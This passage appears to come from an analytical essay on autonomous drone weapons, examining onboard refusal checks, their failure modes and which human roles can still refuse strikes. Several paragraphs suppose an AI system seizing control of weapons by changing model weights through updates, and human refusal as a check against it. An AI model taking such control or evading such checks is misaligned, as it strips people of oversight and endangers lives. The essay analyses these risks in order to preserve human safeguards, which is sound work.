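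The proposal has one large advantage, which is that software on the drone can respond to events that happen too late for a distant operator to act on. If a drone recognises people running across its path 3 seconds before impact and needs 2 seconds to turn, it can miss them without a link to the operator. Such a check might have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia, if the drone could have recognised them and steered somewhere safe. This could be a real improvement over an unguided shell, which can't respond to anything after firing.

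Zee Talat, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, argues in Antena 3's *O problemă majoră de etică a războiului din Ucraina* that language models are fundamentally incapable of moral decisions because they produce probable outputs. This is a good reason not to let a language model judge proportionality, but it is a weaker objection to a simple rule such as "turn away if a child is visible", which requires recognition more than moral judgement.

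The greater weakness is that a built-in check fails along with the rest of the system. Omand doesn't give a formula, but a simple version would be

score = confidence × military value − *w* × expected civilian deaths,

where *w* is the commander's weight on civilian lives and the weapon attacks only if the score is positive. Suppose the confidence is 0.9, the military value is 10 and *w* is 2. With 20 civilians present, the score is 9 − 40 = −31, and the weapon holds back. If the software mistakes their bus for an army truck, it expects no civilian deaths. The score is then 9, and it would still be 9 if *w* were a million.

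The refusal also fails if the supplier has hidden an exception in the code. Tests before delivery might not reveal the exception if it applied only to certain places or dates. The refusal can also fail if a would-be AI controller changes the weights through an update, in which case every weapon that received the update would stop refusing at once.

The log is less useful for a weapon that explodes, because a drone without a link can't transmit it and the copy on board may be destroyed. Ukrainian investigators learned much of what they know about the Zaporizhzhia drones from ones that failed to detonate. A commander's office can keep a record of the weights it set, but that doesn't show what the weapon detected.

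People may also switch the check off. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told RTVI that this would certainly happen, although he suspects AI could follow the laws of war better than humans have.

Omand accepts that his system would operate under human authority but without an individual human decision. By that description, it doesn't provide genuine refusal by an operator. It would work best as an additional safeguard on weapons that people have already had a proper chance to refuse. A small separate module with its own sensor could act as an independent monitor, able to disarm the weapon but never launch or steer it. The module would add weight and cost, and it still couldn't identify who gave the order.

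### Launch crews, planners and maintainers

Once a weapon finishes its attack alone, the people who can refuse are those who prepare it.

| People | What they can know | What their refusal can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Planners | The area, the types of target and who usually goes there | Every mission that needs their plan |
| Staff who load maps and target software | The places and objects in the files, if they can read them | Every drone waiting for those files |
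| Launch crews | The destination, and perhaps a recent picture | Launches from their site, unless another crew takes over |
| Maintainers and software engineers | The weapon's general purpose, but seldom a particular target | Much of the fleet, usually over days or weeks |

Planners are best placed to refuse a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia, because they know the location and can ask why a petrol station is on the list. The staff who load the software could notice that it attacks propane tanks, but only if they have a readable list of its targets and not just an encrypted file from the supplier. Armed forces could encrypt the copy on the weapon to protect it from the enemy and still give their own staff the readable list.

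Maintainers usually fall outside the definition of an operator, because they can't decide whether a particular strike goes ahead. They can still reduce what a force can do. In 1974, Bob Fulton, an inspector at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to work on engines from the Chilean air force's Hawker Hunter jets, which had bombed the presidential palace during the coup the year before. His colleagues joined him, and the engines stayed at the factory for four years. The refusal came too late to affect the coup, and how much it weakened the air force is uncertain. The workers needed no information about future targets, because they objected to what the air force had already done.

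This kind of refusal could matter against an AI system trying to take control, since drones need batteries, repairs and explosives. It offers little protection during a short coup if the drones are already armed and ready. Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that requires humans only at the last step. If software performed that step too, the last people able to refuse would be those who had loaded the drones, perhaps weeks earlier and for a different purpose.

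A force can keep launch crews able to refuse by making them arm each weapon by hand, shortly before launch, with a physical pin or plug that software can't move. The crew should also get the destination and a recent image from a source outside the targeting system. At 15 seconds each, one person needs 16 minutes to arm 64 drones. That is too slow for interceptors defending a city but a modest delay for attacks on fixed targets.
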